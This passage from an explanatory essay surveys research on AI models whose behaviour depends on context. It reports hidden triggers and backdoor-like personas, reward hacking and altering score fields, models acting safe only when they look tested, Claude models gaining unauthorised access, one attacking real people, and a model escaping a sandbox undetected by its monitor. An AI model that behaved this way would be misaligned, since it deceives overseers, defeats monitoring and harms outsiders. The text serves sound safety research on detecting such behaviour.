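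How harmful this GPT-4o model would be in deployment depends on how often its prompts look like code. The following estimates apply only to questions like the eight in the test, which researchers chose because they bring out harmful answers. If 2% of such questions came with the Python format, the format would account for harmful answers to about 0.4% of these questions overall. In a coding product where 60% did, it would account for harmful answers to about 13%.

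The result is a clear case of context-dependent behaviour, and the standard questions missed nearly all of it. However, these models did not learn two proxies for one target, since the harmful training examples were harmful throughout.

Some contexts that trigger a learned behaviour are hard to guess even for someone who knows the training data. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that tends to make it answer as Adolf Hitler when a particular formatting instruction appears, and used the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" throughout training. Without any system prompt, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the training prompt, they nearly always did. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

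The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of these models but brought out the persona in 90% of another model's answers. The models differed only in their random seeds, so a list of contexts compiled from one training run may not apply to the next.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing as broad a range of prompts as possible, or using tools that look for unintended behaviour based on the structure of the training data. They doubt that anyone could search all possible triggers. In the procedure above, an unknown trigger is an untested context with no row in the table, so the range in the bottom row is too narrow by an unknown amount.

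### When an input looks like a test

Whether an input looks like a test can also determine which proxy a model follows. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour directly. The paper describes language models trained in four games with loopholes in the rewards. In one game, models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. In others, they overstated their confidence in their answers, copied text to score better on automatic metrics, or altered a score field they could access.

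Scores on the ordinary task sometimes stayed the same or improved as these habits spread, so watching the scores would not have revealed the habits. Some of the habits carried over to other games to a limited extent. A stronger model could also pass them on to models trained on its outputs.

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

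A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools on each transcript, and a judge scored whether an internal sense of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large this influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. An investigator needs to know both to estimate which proxy will dominate.

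Adding a sentence to the prompt can give some idea of which proxy will decide behaviour after deployment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt. The same sentence hardly changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

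Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI report a seemingly conflicting result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was testing substantially changed their success rate. The rate moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was right or wrong.

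The two findings are compatible, because peralice's sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured. If this explains the difference, classifying contexts only as "test" or "no test" is too coarse, because the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for.

Hsu and Arnesen also compared safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six of their models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what was being tested. Models therefore don't always behave better when they suspect a test.

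Some of the worst behaviour on record came from models that treated real systems as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

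In a separate incident at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a belief that the targets were simulated can't fully explain its behaviour.

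An investigator should therefore vary how much an input looks like a test, just as they would vary brightness. They should present the same conflict inputs with obvious signs of a test, with a stated test objective, and with details copied from real use. Prompts may not change what the model believes. In that case, the investigator could use contrastive finetuning to teach two copies of the model opposite facts about whether they are being tested.

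Realistic test inputs are possible in at least some settings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that none of their models could reliably tell from real deployment data, though they acknowledge that the scenarios cover only some situations. If every conflict test was recognisable as a test, the investigator has not tested the model under ordinary use and has no basis for predicting which proxy will decide its behaviour there.

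### Changes that make old measurements unreliable

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can change which proxy dominates in every row of the table, including contexts absent from the new training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Harmful answers to the standard questions almost disappeared, but with the Python format the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. That is roughly ten harmful answers out of 2,400, so the exact rate is uncertain, though the original model gave none.

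More of the unwanted behaviour remained in an Anthropic experiment that they cite. The developers took models that had learned to exploit their rewards and gave them safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of longer tasks that the models carried out independently. An investigator who repeated only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

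Brown and Young's latent policy gradients imply that what an agent learns from a new goal depends on what it already values, so fine-tuning may not just add a new preference to the old ones.

Removing a cue from the inputs doesn't change the model's weights, but it still requires new measurements. Suppose a hospital crops the tags from its X-rays. If the model used the tag and the patient's position redundantly, it will now rely on position, which had no effect while the tag was there. The dominance of zero that earlier tests gave for position no longer applies.

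The set of conflict inputs also changes. X-rays where the tag disagreed with everything else are no longer conflicts, and X-rays where position disagrees with the disease matter more. If developers instead remove the cue by retraining, both the weights and the conflicts change. The Whac-A-Mole result shows that errors from another cue can then become much more common.

Running a fixed set of conflict inputs from each known context after every update takes less work than repeating every test. The full procedure is then needed only if a score changes by more than its sampling error. Inputs from known contexts can't detect a trigger that the update has just introduced, so the set should also include some prompts that resemble the new training data.

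### Using disagreement to notice a change

After release, nobody knows the right answer for most inputs, so the operator can't measure accuracy directly. But the operator can measure *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, without any labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that agreement can be used to predict accuracy.

For many image data sets, plotting the accuracy of different networks on familiar data against their accuracy on new data gives nearly a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* found that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of networks also falls on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the operator can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy on new data.

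Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 70% of new ones, and another pair on 96% and 82%. The line through these points has a slope of 2 and an intercept of −110. A network with 93% accuracy on familiar data should then score about 2 × 93 − 110 = 76% on the new data. (The real method uses many pairs and rescales the percentages before fitting the line.)

In the experiments, this method predicted accuracy better than earlier methods did. The relationship doesn't always hold, but the operator can check whether agreement falls on a line before relying on it.

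The method gives an average for the new data, so it can't show which proxy caused a loss of accuracy. It can also miss the loss if every network relies on the same proxy. For example, when ducks appear on lawns, a network that scores 3a and one that scores 2a + b agree on the wrong answer, "land bird".

Comparing models that use different cues, such as those D-BAT and DivDis produce, would be a better way to find conflicts. If one model follows the background and the other follows the bill, their disagreements show roughly how many conflict inputs are arriving, after allowing for ordinary mistakes. If each model independently misreads its cue on 2% of inputs, they will disagree on 3.9% even when there are no conflicts. They will disagree on 4.8% if 1% of inputs are conflicts, and on 13.1% if 10% are. The tenfold increase in conflicts from the park example would therefore be easy to see, provided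 the two models still used their separate cues on the new photographs.

### Looking for an unusual internal route

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses the deployed model's internals to flag outputs that the model seems to have reached in an unusual way, whether or not they look wrong. This would suit a model with several proxies, because a switch from one to another could raise an alarm before anybody knew which answer was right.

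*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early version. It used language models that researchers had trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. *Probes*, small classifiers that read the model's activations, estimated at each layer whether a statement was true. The detector fitted a Gaussian distribution to the probes' outputs on easy questions with Alice, then gave each new input x the score

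√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of the trusted examples and Σ describes how their probe outputs vary together. A high score means that the combination is unusual.

Suppose the outputs of two probes each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that gives (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0 from the mean. An input that gives (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5 because the probes rarely disagree this much, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

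The detector had to tell hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice. This is more realistic than testing on easy questions, since people may be able to verify normal behaviour only on easy ones. It also means a detector can fail by flagging questions just because they're hard.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on models of this kind. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, so an operator can't assume that a detector that works on one task will work on another. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may already be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

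One difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and similar methods identify which features are active, but a mechanism consists of the weights that compute with them. Two inputs can activate the same features and still go through different weights.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to compare mechanisms through the model's weights. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate how the model's output on one example would change if another example counted slightly more or less in training. If the outputs on two examples depend on the same weights in the same way, changing how much one example counts should affect the output on the other. An output is suspicious if it has little such connection to a trusted set of normal examples. The defender needs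 the trained weights and the trusted set, but doesn't need to know how the model was trained.

All these detectors define normal behaviour by the trusted examples. If the bird classifier judged those examples by their backgrounds, then judging a duck by the lawn behind it counts as normal, and the detectors have no anomaly to find. They should more easily detect a switch to a backup cue when the background disappears, or a switch to the bill in dark photographs if all the trusted photographs were bright. They are therefore better suited to detecting conditional and redundant use than to detecting a proxy that the model uses on every input.

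False alarms are also a problem when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 outputs comes from an unusual mechanism, and a detector catches 90% of these but flags 5% of normal outputs. Out of a million outputs, it will flag about 900 real anomalies and 50,000 normal outputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. This may be acceptable if a second, slower test can examine the flagged outputs, but not if each alarm stops the system.

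Operators could rely less on internal detectors if a model's actions and written reasoning were easy to monitor. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind UK AISI's results, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

In one test, UK AISI told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. When Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape, it succeeded without setting off the monitor 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The 16% figure is more relevant than the 45% figure after deployment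 only if the model would refuse as often when the situation didn't look like a test.
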